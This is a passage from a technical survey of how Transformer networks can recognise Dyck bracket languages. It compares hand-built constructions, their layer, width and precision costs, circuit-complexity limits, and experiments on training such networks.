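The position part of the score is always between 0 and 1. A matched token has 1 subtracted from its score, which puts it below every unmatched token. Among the unmatched tokens, the nearest scores highest.

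The feed-forward part then compares the token with what the heads fetched, using Boolean gates made of ReLU units. Let L be the token that the left head fetched and R the one that the right head fetched. The match bit becomes 1 if it was already 1 or if either of these holds:

- o_i AND NOT o_R AND SAME(t_i, t_R)
- NOT o_i AND o_L AND SAME(t_i, t_L)

The error bit follows the same rule with NOT SAME in place of SAME. Each round compares an opening bracket with its right neighbour and a closing bracket with its left neighbour. If one opens and the other closes, they match when their types are the same and produce an error when their types differ. If both open or both close, nothing changes in that round.

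The next table shows the run on `([]{()})`, which has depth 3. With the start and end tokens, n is 10.

| | Start | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` | `}` | `)` | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Match bit after round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-head scores from `}` in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | | | |
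| Match bit after round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match bit after round 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2, `}` skips the matched pair between the braces and finds `{`, which has the highest score, 0.5. The pairs `[]` and `{}` are at the same depth but disappear in different rounds, because the round depends on how much nesting a pair has inside it.

In the last layer, position j has the score e_j + 1 − m_j and the value (e_j, m_j). The score is 0 for a matched token, 1 for an unmatched one and 2 for one in error. Hard attention picks the position with the highest score, so the last position receives (0, 1) only if every token is matched, and the network accepts only in that case.

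### Why D rounds are enough, and why D + 1 levels are too many

A pair has height 1 if it has nothing inside it, and otherwise its height is one more than the greatest height among the pairs inside it. In a Dyck-k string, round r cancels exactly the pairs of height r. The pairs inside such a pair were cancelled in earlier rounds, so its two brackets are each other's nearest unmatched neighbours. A taller pair still has unmatched brackets inside it. The first of these is an opening bracket and the last is a closing one, so each outer bracket's nearest unmatched neighbour inside the pair faces the same way as it does, and the rules do not cancel the pair.

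A pair of height h is the outermost of h pairs nested inside one another. If the string is never deeper than D, no pair has height greater than D, so D rounds cancel every pair.

The network cannot accept a wrong string either. Each cancellation removes an opening and a closing bracket of the same type with nothing left between them, which never changes whether a string belongs to Dyck-k. If the network cancels every bracket, only the empty string remains, so the original string was in the language. If doing so takes at most D rounds, the original string's depth was at most D.

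A string with D + 1 levels of nesting has a pair of height D + 1, which is still unmatched after D rounds. A network built for D = 2 therefore rejects `((()))`, which is correct for Dyck-(1,2) but not for Dyck-1. Each further level of nesting requires one more layer.

Hahn's theorem on hard attention implies that no arrangement of the same parts could remove the limit altogether. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, study a closely related model that uses hard attention, lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it and not to itself, and has no position embeddings. They show that these networks recognise exactly the star-free languages, a class that includes Dyck-(k,D) but not Dyck-k.

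Their result also suggests that the encoding i/n, which takes more bits to store as strings get longer, is convenient but not necessary. If hard attention breaks ties in favour of the nearest position, the match bit alone is enough to find the nearest unmatched token.

Going from one level of nesting to two already requires more expressive power. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* considers a weaker logic that can refer only to the previous position or to some earlier position. This logic can define the bracket strings of depth 1 but not those of depth 2. When cancelling pairs, round 1 needs only adjacent tokens, whereas round 2 has to skip over tokens that are already matched.

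### Two gaps in the printed rules

As printed, the error rule rejects `([])`. Round 1 matches `[` with `]`. In round 2, the nearest unmatched token to the right of `[` is `)`, a closing bracket of a different type, so the rule sets the error bit of `[`. It also sets the error bit of `]`, because the nearest unmatched token to its left is `(`. Letting the error bit change only at tokens whose match bit is still 0 fixes this.

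The procedure also works without the error bit. Two brackets that clash remain each other's nearest unmatched neighbours in every later round, so neither can match anything else. They are still unmatched at the end, so the last layer rejects the string.

The other gap concerns the start and end tokens, which need a type code that no bracket has. If they had the same code as the round brackets, `)` would match the start token and `(` would match the end token, so the network would accept `)(`. They also need to share one code, because they become neighbours once all the brackets have cancelled, and different codes would count as a clash. They then cancel like an outermost pair, but only if a round is left over. A string of depth exactly D uses all D rounds, so its start and end tokens remain unmatched, and the last layer would reject it. The simplest repair is to have the feed-forward part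 of round D set their match bits to 1.

### Cancelling or counting

Cancelling avoids the most delicate parts of depth counting, namely the quotient correction, the depth angles and layer normalisation. Because it has no layer normalisation, it is unaffected by the small constant ε that software adds there. Every stored number is a bit, except the fixed position i/n and the type codes.

The network needs more layers instead. With a depth limit of 2, it has three layers, as many as Yao and colleagues' depth-counting recogniser. With a limit of 4, it has five, as many as Hayakawa and Sato's network. With a limit of 15, it needs 16, while the other two still need three and five.

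Attention must also run in both directions, because an opening bracket's match bit can be set only by attending to a later position. Under a causal mask, that bit would stay 0. The last bracket of `([])` would then attend to `[`, which is still marked unmatched, instead of `(`.

This makes cancelling awkward for prediction. Yao and colleagues do give a generator with D layers, which works by adding a special token after the prefix and reading the prediction there. In each round this token can pair off one unclosed bracket. The first such bracket determines which type may close next, and the number of pairings gives the depth. D rounds are enough, because above an unclosed bracket at depth d there is room for only D − d further levels, and those disappear in the first D − d rounds. (The printed rules let two tokens match only if their types agree, so the special token needs an exception that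 they omit.)

A generator can also serve as a recogniser, because a string belongs to the language exactly when every symbol in it, including the end marker, is legal in its position (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026). A causal depth-counting network predicts the legal next symbols for all prefixes in a single pass. The cancelling generator has to process each prefix from scratch, because a new closing bracket changes the bits of earlier tokens.

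Cancelling is therefore the better choice for a network that reads whole strings, has a small depth limit known in advance, and can attend to only one position at a time. It also finds both members of every pair, whereas the depth-counting networks look up partners only for closing brackets. Counting is better for deep or unlimited nesting, and for any network that has to use a causal mask. Soft attention can also cancel pairs if the attention scores are multiplied by a factor that Yao and colleagues put at order n·log(nD).

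### The Cookbook's network for depth 2

Yang and colleagues' Cookbook includes a small version of the method that recognises strings of one bracket type nested at most two deep, a language they call Dyck-1-2. Each token starts with the vector (o, 1, 0, 0, i/n), where o is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The second entry is an active bit a, which is 1 while the bracket has no partner, the reverse of Yao and colleagues' match bit. The two zeros leave room for information that attention fetches from the token's neighbours.

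Their example is `(())(()())`. The first layer fetches the immediate neighbours and switches off the active bits at positions 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The brackets still active form `()()`, which the second layer cancels. The network accepts if every active bit is then 0.

This version has neither an error bit nor start and end tokens, so it avoids both gaps in the 2021 rules. However, the score printed for the second layer, j/n − (a_j − 1), is wrong because it adds 1 to the scores of matched tokens instead of subtracting 1. In the example, the `)` at position 4 should find the `(` at position 1. The printed score gives that `(` 0.1 and the matched `)` at position 3 a score of 1.3, so position 4 stays active and the network rejects a valid string. The correct score is j/n + (a_j − 1), with 1 − j/n in place of j/n for the head that looks to the right.

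For the final test, Yang and colleagues refer back to their Dyck-1 network, which relies on an outside check or a fixed maximum length. An easier way is to add one more hard-attention layer that fetches the largest of the active bits, as Yao and colleagues' last layer does. The active bits are exactly 0 or 1, so the result does not shrink as the input gets longer.

To handle k types and depth D, the procedure repeats the second step D times and stores each bracket's type and whether it opens or closes as one signed integer between −k and k. A closing bracket then matches its neighbour if the two integers sum to zero.

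### What the algebraic verification covers

*An Algebra of Transformers* uses this network as one of its three test cases. Its method comes from process algebra, a way of reasoning about programs as sequences of actions. It represents the network as a chain of actions that starts by reading the string, continues through steps such as embedding, attention and addition, and ends by outputting the active bits. The paper proves that, seen from outside, the process reads a string, outputs the final active bits and goes back to waiting for input.

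To prove this, the paper replaces every internal action with a silent step. This leaves eighteen silent steps between input and output, and the axioms of the algebra allow all of them to be dropped. The argument doesn't depend on what the internal actions compute, so the same equation would hold for a network with the flipped score, which rejects `(())(()())`. The paper repeats the flipped formula next to a correct definition of the nearest active bracket on each side, which the formula contradicts.

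The network recognises Dyck-1-2 because all active bits are 0 exactly when the string is in the language. The paper states this equivalence without proving it, although it derives the corresponding criterion for the Dyck-1 network from the formulas. It leaves the test for zeros to the environment. The equivalence follows from the argument about pair heights above, with D = 2.

### From bracket pairs to grammars

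*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) gives a similar procedure for a wider class of grammars, in which every derivation tree has the same number of levels, d, and no symbol can contain itself. The network must predict the next word, and it succeeds if it gives words that cannot come next a total probability of at most ε, for any chosen ε above 0.

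Their network has d Transformer blocks, one for each level of the tree, followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. Each block replaces a group of neighbouring symbols with their parent, whereas a block in a bracket network cancels a pair. An attention head gathers the children, and the feed-forward part looks up the rule that produced them. The remaining layers work down from the top level to the words, finding which symbols could come next at each level. In the paper's example, which uses a grammar with three levels and ten words, a seven-word prefix reduces to one finished phrase, one finished sub-phrase and a single word, and only two words can follow.

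These networks need only a causal mask because each head handles one tree shape, and that shape fixes which positions belong together. Attention therefore does not have to search for the children, and tokens do not have to record that an earlier layer has used them. The attention weights depend only on position, and the construction omits the softmax.

The drawback is that every block needs one head for each possible tree shape. If the trees mirrored the nesting, the 512 ways of arranging ten bracket pairs at most two deep would take 512 heads. Yao and colleagues' three heads handle all 512, because the match bits let attention find matching brackets in any arrangement. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English sentences.

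Their languages are also finite, so a large enough network could memorise them, and the theorem's contribution is a bound on network size. Even a few tree shapes can yield exponentially many sentences. The theorem does not cover Dyck-(k,D), because strings such as `()()()…` can be any length even though their depth is bounded.

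## What the construction costs: layers, width, precision and weight size

A hand-built Transformer may need many layers, wide vectors, numbers stored to many bits of precision, or very large weights. Theorems about bracket languages usually state only the number of layers and the width. In the five-layer network for Dyck-k, precision and weight size also grow with the length of the string.

### The published constructions side by side

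The earliest network in the next table is the only one from work not described above. Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal built it in 2020 for Shuffle-Dyck-k, the language in which each bracket type only has to balance separately. Hayakawa and Sato include it in their comparison of earlier results, which gives widths but no layer counts.

| Source | Language | Task | Layers | Width | Position information | Attention |
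|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal | Shuffle-Dyck-k | recognise | – | O(k) | mask only | soft |
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-(k,D) | recognise | D + 1 | O(log k) | i/n, masks in both directions | hard |
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-(k,D) | recognise | 3 | O(log k) | i/n | soft |
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-(k,D) | generate | 2 | O(log k) | i/n | soft |
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-k | generate | 2 | O(log k) | i/n, i/n³ and n | soft |
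| *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* | Dyck-(k,D) | generate | 2 | O(k²D²) | start token | soft |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck-k | recognise | 5 | O(log k) | start token | soft |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Dyck-k | generate | 3 | O(log k) | start token | soft |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Shuffle-Dyck-k | recognise | 3 | O(log k) | start token | soft |
| Hayakawa and Sato | Shuffle-Dyck-k | generate | 3 | O(k) | start token | soft |

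Papers differ in what they count as a layer. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, for example, the second layer contains a six-layer feed-forward block, whereas Hayakawa and Sato allow only one ReLU step per layer.

The number of layers needed can depend on how the Transformer is allowed to normalise its entries. Jerad and colleagues use an idealised Transformer with multi-pre-norm, which lets it normalise separate groups of entries independently. With multi-pre-norm, one layer could do the counting that takes three layers in the five-layer network, which would reduce the total from five layers to three.

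The layer counts for Shuffle-Dyck-k are also loose. The recogniser in the printed proof has four layers, although the theorem states three. One of the four computes a position code that no later step uses, so a designer can drop that layer. The printed proof for the generator goes from its first layer straight to the output map, which suggests that one layer would be enough.

The width column omits constant factors, and the k²D² entry, unlike the others, is the width of the six-layer feed-forward block. With eight bracket types and a depth limit of 10, k²D² is 6,400. The theorem behind this entry is meant to show that the second layer can work with a large family of attention patterns, including a uniform one, rather than to keep the network small. The wide feed-forward block does the computation that attention does not.

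The width of the five-layer network can be found by counting the entries in the proof's vectors. With m entries per type code, a vector holds 2m + 18 numbers by the end. Eight types therefore need a width of 24, a thousand types need 38 and a million need 58. Each layer has five square matrices of that size, so with eight types the five layers have 14,400 weights in total, nearly all of them zero. This count leaves out the embedding table and, in a generator, the output layer. Both have an entry for every symbol, so the total number of weights still grows at least in proportion to k.

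### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer cannot recognise even Dyck-(2,2) unless its width grows with the string. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, prove that a one-layer Transformer for strings of length N must satisfy

width × heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3(p + log N))

where p is the number of bits per scalar. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input.

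Suppose Alice knows the symbols at the odd positions of a string, Bob knows those at the even positions, and both know the network's weights. The attention output at the last position is a ratio of two sums over positions. Alice and Bob first exchange their highest attention scores and subtract the larger one from every score, which keeps the exponentials within the range of p-bit numbers. Each then computes their share of both sums and sends it to the other, after which both know the network's answer. The whole exchange takes 3 × width × heads × (p + log N) bits, so a narrower network needs less communication.

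Alice and Bob cannot decide membership in Dyck-(2,2) with a short conversation, however. After any odd number of symbols the depth is odd, and in a member string it lies between 0 and 2, so it must be 1. If Alice's next symbol opens a bracket, Bob's symbol just before it must have closed the bracket that was open. If her next symbol closes a bracket, Bob's must have opened one of the same type. Alice's symbols therefore determine all of Bob's, and by similar reasoning Bob's determine all of Alice's.

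There are two choices for the first symbol, four for each later pair and one for the last, so the language has 2^(N−1) members of length N. If two different members led to the same conversation, combining Alice's half of one with Bob's half of the other would lead to that conversation too. Alice and Bob would then accept the combined string, which is not in the language. So there must be at least 2^(N−1) different conversations, which takes N − 1 bits.

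Removing the depth limit does not eliminate the lower bound on a one-layer network's width. In strings such as `()[]()`, Alice holds the opening brackets and Bob holds the closing ones. Comparing their types takes N/2 bits of communication, so a one-layer network for Dyck-2 needs at least about half the width that the theorem requires for Dyck-(2,2).

The bound is weak at ordinary lengths. With 32-bit numbers, strings of 1,000 brackets require width × heads to be at least 8, and strings of a million require about 6,400. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, one-layer Transformers of width 256 recognised Dyck-(2,2) almost perfectly up to length 100 but struggled at longer lengths, up to 400. The theorem requires a width of only 4 at length 400, so it does not explain why they struggled. Two-layer Transformers of width 64 recognised the language almost perfectly at length 400.

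The method also applies only to one-layer Transformers. A two-layer Transformer of logarithmic width can test whether the two halves of a string are equal. In the first layer, each position in the second half retrieves the symbol at the matching position in the first half and compares it with its own. The second layer averages the mismatches. If Alice and Bob each held one half, they would need to exchange a number of bits proportional to N to run the same test, so a short communication protocol cannot simulate every two-layer Transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave limits on two layers as an open question. Their theorem does not show that a recogniser for Dyck-k needs five layers, or even three.

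### Lower limits on width and memory

A width of order log k is enough for Dyck-k because at most one of the k closing types is legal at any point, so it takes little information to determine which symbols can come next. In Shuffle-Dyck-k, any subset of the types may be open, which gives 2^k situations. Hayakawa and Sato prove that no network can generate this language if its width grows more slowly than k/log k.

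A direct argument gives a sharper lower limit on width. The output layer computes each symbol's score as a linear function of the final vector. A closing bracket is either legal, with a fixed probability relative to some opening bracket, or illegal, with a probability near zero. For each of the k closing types, a flat boundary in the space of final vectors must separate these two cases. The k boundaries have to cut the space into 2^k regions, which is impossible in fewer than k dimensions. The generator in the table has a width of order k, so it is as narrow as possible up to a constant factor.

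Recurrent networks face a different limit because they have to store the stack of open brackets in their hidden state. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network needs memory proportional to D log k to generate Dyck-(k,D), and built one that achieves this. There are k^D possible stacks at depth D, and the hidden state has to distinguish them all. With eight bracket types and a depth limit of 3, distinguishing the 512 stacks at full depth takes 9 bits.

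Yao and colleagues present their O(log k) width as a memory advantage because it does not depend on D. This advantage holds per token and per layer. Hewitt and colleagues assume a constant number of bits per scalar for their recurrent network, whereas Yao and colleagues need a number that grows with log n. The Transformer also keeps a vector for every token, and its running time usually grows with the square of the sequence length rather than linearly. For shallow nesting, the recurrent network stores far less in total.

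Without a depth limit, the comparison reverses. Suppose a string starts with N/2 opening brackets of any types. If two different prefixes of this kind left a recurrent network in the same state, the network would wrongly accept one prefix followed by the closing brackets that match the other. The state therefore needs at least (N/2)·log2 k bits, which is 500 bits for two types and 1,000 brackets, so no recurrent network of fixed size and fixed precision can recognise Dyck-2 at every length.

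### One set of weights or one for each length

Three constants in the five-layer network must grow with the string's length. C1 and C2 multiply the attention scores in the partner search, and C5 multiplies those in the layer that gathers the errors. Hayakawa and Sato do not give the estimates below, which come from working through the formulas in the proof.

C1 has to make a bracket at the wrong depth lose more than it can gain by being nearer. This is certain if C1 is at least 1/(1 − cos δ), where δ is the angle between the codes of two neighbouring depths. When a, the start token's attention score in the counting layers, is 0, the tangent of δ for depths d and d + 1 is 1/(d² + d + 1). Since 1 − cos δ is about δ²/2 for small angles,

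1/(1 − cos δ) ≈ 2(d² + d + 1)²

That is about 340 at depth 3, 25,000 at depth 10 and 200 million at depth 100. The fourth power arises because the angles shrink with the square of the depth, and near its peak the cosine falls with the square of the angle.

The condition is stricter than necessary, but no fixed C1 works for every string. Consider a string of h opening square brackets, then h copies of `()`, then h closing square brackets. The first `]` should attend to the innermost `[`, at position h, but the last `(` is much nearer, though at the wrong depth, h + 1. For the correct bracket to score higher, C1 must exceed roughly (4/3)·h³. With h = 10, the string has 40 brackets and C1 must exceed about 1,600. For any fixed C1 and a, a large enough h makes the network reject this valid string, even with hard attention.

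C2 has to separate candidates at the same depth, which differ only in position. The hard case is a long run of `()` followed by `[]`. With a = 0 and n brackets, the position terms of the last two candidates differ by about 2/n². To give the correct candidate a share p of the attention, C2 must be about (n²/2)·ln(1/(1 − p)). With eight bracket types, p has to exceed 91.7 per cent, so C2 must be about 1.2 million for 1,000 brackets.

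Increasing a spreads out the codes of large depths and late positions but shrinks the final margin, which is about 0.35/e^a for large a. The next table shows this trade-off for eight bracket types and strings of up to 1,000 brackets, nested up to 500 deep. C1 follows the cautious condition.

| e^a | C1 | C2 | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 billion | 1.2 million | 0.25 |
| 100 | 13 million | 12,500 | 0.0035 |
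| 500 | 2.0 million | 3,100 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 million | 2,500 | 0.00035 |

C1 is smallest when e^a is about equal to the greatest depth, n/2. It is then about 2n², compared with n⁴/8 for a = 0, and C2 grows in proportion to n instead of n². Reaching e^a = 500 requires a weight of only a = 6.2. A designer can restore the lost margin by multiplying the last linear map by a factor of order n, which is still small compared with C1. The leftover error signal must also stay below the smaller bias, but this raises C5 only from about 8 to about 14 in this example, because C5 depends on a logarithm.

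The proof therefore gives a family of networks, one for each maximum length, that have the same number of layers and the same width but differ in a few weights. This is a mild form of non-uniformity. A short formula computes the weights from the length, so they cannot contain the hidden answers that Yang and colleagues worry about. The unbounded generator of Yao and colleagues also depends on the length, but through its input, since the position encoding contains n and i/n³.

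Other constructions keep the weights fixed and let the number of layers grow. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), for any regular language, a single set of weights can recognise strings of every length if the number of times the network runs its layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. That covers Dyck-(k,D), which is regular, but not Dyck-k. An earlier construction for regular languages also used logarithmic depth, but its weights depended on the input length. The 2025 result can also be used to estimate how long a string a network with a given number of layers can handle.

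### How many bits the numbers need

Hayakawa and Sato's proof assumes infinite precision and sometimes uses very large values, so they ask whether the construction would also work with finite-precision floating-point numbers. They point out that practitioners now often store model weights in 16, 8 or even 4 bits.

An attention score in the partner search combines a depth part and a position part. The depth part is of size C1, about 2n² at the best choice of a, while the position part differs by only about 0.8/n between neighbouring candidates. The score must therefore be accurate to about one part in 2.5n³, which takes roughly 3·log2 n + 1 significant bits.

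An input of 1,000 brackets needs 31 bits of precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for about 190 brackets. A 64-bit number has 53, enough for about 150,000, and a 16-bit number has 11, enough for nine. With a = 0, 32-bit numbers are enough for only about 25 brackets. These estimates ignore the rounding errors that build up in earlier steps, so the real limits are somewhat lower.

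Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can recognise Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. Intuitively, if precision grows that slowly, a fixed-width vector eventually has too few bits to give n positions different codes. They consider log n bits a small overhead for a system that already stores n tokens.

This limit must depend on how the network gets information about token order, because the hard-attention networks of Yang, Chiang and Angluin recognise Dyck-(k,D) without position codes. Their tie-breaking rule provides the order information that Yao and colleagues store in numerical position codes.

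Width can also replace precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs a network with one head per layer that recognises a given regular language up to a chosen maximum length. Every weight and activation takes one of three values. The network stores each position in binary across several entries instead of as one precise number, so its width and number of layers both grow with the logarithm of the maximum length. These bounds omit a factor that depends on the language's finite-state machine. For Dyck-(k,D) that machine has more than k^D states, so the method suits shallow nesting and few bracket types.

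The other limitation Hayakawa and Sato name is the unusual position of layer normalisation, inside the feed-forward block. The proof needs the first matrix to pick out the two numbers that encode depth before the layer rescales them. A standard layer that normalises before the block divides the whole vector by one factor, which also depends on the type codes and everything else stored there. The depth pair would then keep its direction but not reach a fixed length. Multi-pre-norm would solve this because it can normalise the pair alone, so the construction depends more on selective normalisation than on where the normalisation happens.

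### Dyck-k among circuit classes

Circuit complexity lets us compare these requirements with those of other parallel machines. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that takes a fixed number of inputs, so a language needs a separate circuit for each input length. AC0 is the class of languages that circuits can decide with a constant number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1.

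Dyck-(k,D) is in AC0 because it is star-free, but Dyck-k is not, even with one bracket type. If it were, AC0 circuits could compute majority, which theorists proved impossible in the 1980s. The reduction turns n bits into brackets, with `(` for each 1 and `)` for each 0, then adds n opening brackets at the front and m closing brackets at the end. The result is balanced exactly when m equals n plus the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. The 1s are therefore in the majority exactly when the result is balanced for some m from n + 1 to 2n, which a circuit can check by testing each m and combining the answers with an OR gate.

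David Mix Barrington and James Corbett proved in 1989 that Dyck-k is in TC0 for any fixed number of types, which means that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can recognise it. The idea is similar to that of the five-layer network. Majority gates can count the depth at every position, and a constant number of AND and OR layers can then check that each closing bracket has the same type as the nearest earlier opening bracket at the right depth.

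*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* explains that the analyses placing soft-attention Transformers inside TC0 usually let precision grow with log n. With a fixed number of bits, softmax Transformers are in AC0, a result the paper credits to London and Kanade (2025). Together with the majority argument, this means that any fixed-size softmax Transformer that recognises Dyck-1 at every length needs precision that grows with the input length.

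TC0 is only an upper bound, so a particular kind of Transformer may still fail to recognise some languages in it. For example, programs in the programming language C-RASP compile into Transformers, but they can move information between positions only by counting the earlier positions that satisfy some condition, which corresponds to uniform attention. A C-RASP program can recognise Dyck-1 by comparing counts of opening and closing brackets, but no C-RASP program recognises Dyck-2.

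The reason is again communication. We can write one bit string as a row of opening brackets, with round for 0 and square for 1, and another in reverse order as a row of closing brackets. The combined sequence is in Dyck-2 exactly when the two strings are equal. To check this, the second half must receive all the bits of the first, but a fixed program can pass on only a fixed number of counts, which amount to order log n bits. The five-layer network avoids the problem because attention selects which earlier token each closing bracket reads. For bounded depth, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* does give a C-RASP program, but it needs on the order of kD separate values per position, while the attention-based networks need log k.

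The same paper bounds how much information has to pass from the beginning of a string to its end. In the model it uses, the later part of the string receives a summary of a bits and may also look up b earlier tokens. Recognising Dyck-k at lengths up to N requires

a + log2(b + 1) ≥ log2 N − a constant

Either the summary contains about log N bits, or the number of tokens looked up is proportional to N. The counting layers of the five-layer network look up that many tokens, because they average over every earlier one. No theorem connects this model to Transformers, so the inequality is a guide for them but not a proven limit.

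### General context-free languages

Recognising Dyck-k takes fewer resources than recognising context-free languages in general. If the circuit class TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, as conjectured, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise all regular languages, let alone all context-free ones, because recognising regular languages is as hard as any problem in NC1. Jerad and colleagues therefore give the Transformer two extra resources, looping and padding, which both grow with the input length N. Looping runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Padding adds blank symbols after the input and uses their vectors as workspace.

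| Languages | Padding symbols | Looped layers | Padding at N = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | O(N⁶) | O(log N) | 1 trillion |
| Unambiguous | O(N³) | O(log² N) | 1 million |
| Unambiguous and linear | O(N²) | O(log N) | 10,000 |

A grammar is unambiguous if every string has at most one parse, and linear if the right-hand side of each rule has at most one symbol that the rules can expand.

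The general algorithm proves statements of the form "symbol A can produce the part of the string from position i to position j" by splitting long ones into shorter ones. If it only split a part into two neighbouring pieces, a lopsided parse tree could take about N rounds. It therefore also uses statements with a gap, of the form "A can produce everything from i to j except an inner part from p to q, assuming another symbol produces that part". Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, so a well-chosen gap halves the problem and log N rounds are enough.

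The algorithm tries all possible gaps in parallel because the right one is not known in advance. A statement with a gap involves four positions, and splitting it involves two more, which accounts for the sixth power. The construction assumes that attention averages over tied positions and that numbers have order log N bits.

The usual grammar for Dyck-k is unambiguous, but its rules have two expandable symbols, one inside the brackets and one after them. The general theorem would therefore give a network with order N³ padding symbols and log² N loops. The five-layer network uses neither because it finds each bracket's partner from depth alone, a shortcut that most grammars don't allow, and so doesn't have to search over possible splits.

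Jerad and colleagues also trained Transformers with and without looping and padding. The looped and padded models were often more accurate, and the largest gains, four to eight percentage points, came on harder languages such as Dyck-2 and palindromes. The gain on Dyck-2 is not explained by a limit on what a fixed number of layers can express, since five layers are enough to recognise it.

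## Can training find such weights?

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error on training data, reaches weights that process brackets correctly. It also does not show whether the trained weights still work on strings longer or more deeply nested than those in the training data. Weights that work on the training data may fail on such strings, because many different rules agree on all short strings but disagree on long ones.

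### The first training experiments

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer Transformers on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 76 to 126. At every position the network had to predict all the symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all these sets were right. They also trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, of about the same size, and trained both kinds of network with and without a start symbol. The table gives the percentage of correct strings.

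| Language | Test length | Transformer, start symbol | Transformer, no start symbol | LSTM, no start symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 76–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dyck-1 | 102–126 | 100 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Dyck-2 | 76–100 | 93.3 | 14.5 | 88.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 102–126 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Dyck-4 | 76–100 | 93.8 | 42.9 | 78.9 |
| Dyck-4 | 102–126 | 72.4 | 9.1 | 60.2 |

Dyck-1 was easy for every network, as expected, because recognising it requires only the sign of an average. On Dyck-2, which has two bracket types, even the better Transformer lost a third of its accuracy when the strings were about a quarter longer. The Transformer with a start symbol also became less accurate as depth increased, falling from about 94 per cent at depth 10 to about 72 per cent at depth 20.

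The start symbol made a very large difference, which Ebrahimi and colleagues say is because it can stand for an empty stack. They also found that Transformers did better with more bracket types while LSTMs did worse. They attribute the Transformers' improvement to more varied training data, since a training set for four types also contains strings that use only two or three.

### Position encodings and longer strings

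Yao and colleagues suspected that the usual position encodings caused poor results on long strings. They trained Transformers to predict the next symbol of Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 brackets and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. The networks had one attention head, a width of 30 and between one and ten layers.

The experiment compared three ways of encoding position. The two standard ones add either a learned vector or a fixed pattern of sine and cosine waves to the token's embedding. The third, used in the proof, puts a single number in its own vector entry. The proof divides the position i by the string length n, but the experiment divided it by 6000 so that each position had the same code in every string.

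With two or more layers, all three encodings gave near-perfect accuracy on strings of the training lengths. On the longer strings, only the single number did, and it stayed near perfect even with ten layers. A learned encoding is useless at position 701, because training never updated that vector. The waves produce combinations that did not occur in training. The single number is also new beyond position 700, but it keeps rising at the same rate, so a rule such as "prefer the larger number" still picks the later of two brackets.

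The test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper, since the language allows nesting only to depth 10. The experiment therefore supports generalisation only to longer strings. Yao and colleagues suspect that the depth code in their proof is hard to learn for unlimited depth, and suggest that this is why the networks of Ebrahimi and colleagues got worse as nesting deepened.

They also compared two-layer Transformers with one-layer LSTMs at widths from 10 to 100. On the longer strings, the Transformer passed 90 per cent at a width of 20 and 95 per cent at 30, while the LSTM needed widths of 40 and 50. They then repeated the comparison on 16 languages, with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and depth limits of 3, 5, 10 or 15, choosing the best width up to 50. The maximum training length rose with depth, from 84 symbols at depth 3 to 1,620 at depth 15, and the test strings were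 up to twice as long. On all 16 languages, the Transformer scored above 99.9 per cent within the training lengths and above 94 per cent beyond them. The LSTM fell below 80 per cent on the three languages with the most types and depth: (32,15), (128,10) and (128,15). This would be expected if the LSTM has to store a whole stack in 50 numbers.

The single-number encoding did not help with ordinary text. A language model trained with it on WikiText-103 ended with a validation loss of 1.55, against 1.31 for learned encodings.

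Hayakawa and Sato went further and removed the positional encoding, as their theorems allow. They trained networks of one to ten layers on 100,000 Dyck-k strings of up to 700 symbols, for k from 1 to 16, and tested them on strings of up to 840 symbols. They scored positions up to 700 and positions 701 to 840 separately and averaged over five random seeds. On Dyck-8, networks with a positional encoding were more accurate up to position 700, but their accuracy fell sharply after that, while the accuracy of networks without one fell only slightly.

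This is a mild test of generalisation. The strings are at most 20 per cent longer, and their typical depth grows only with the square root of length, because the random process that generates them opens and closes brackets equally often. So the later positions are about 10 per cent deeper than the earlier ones.

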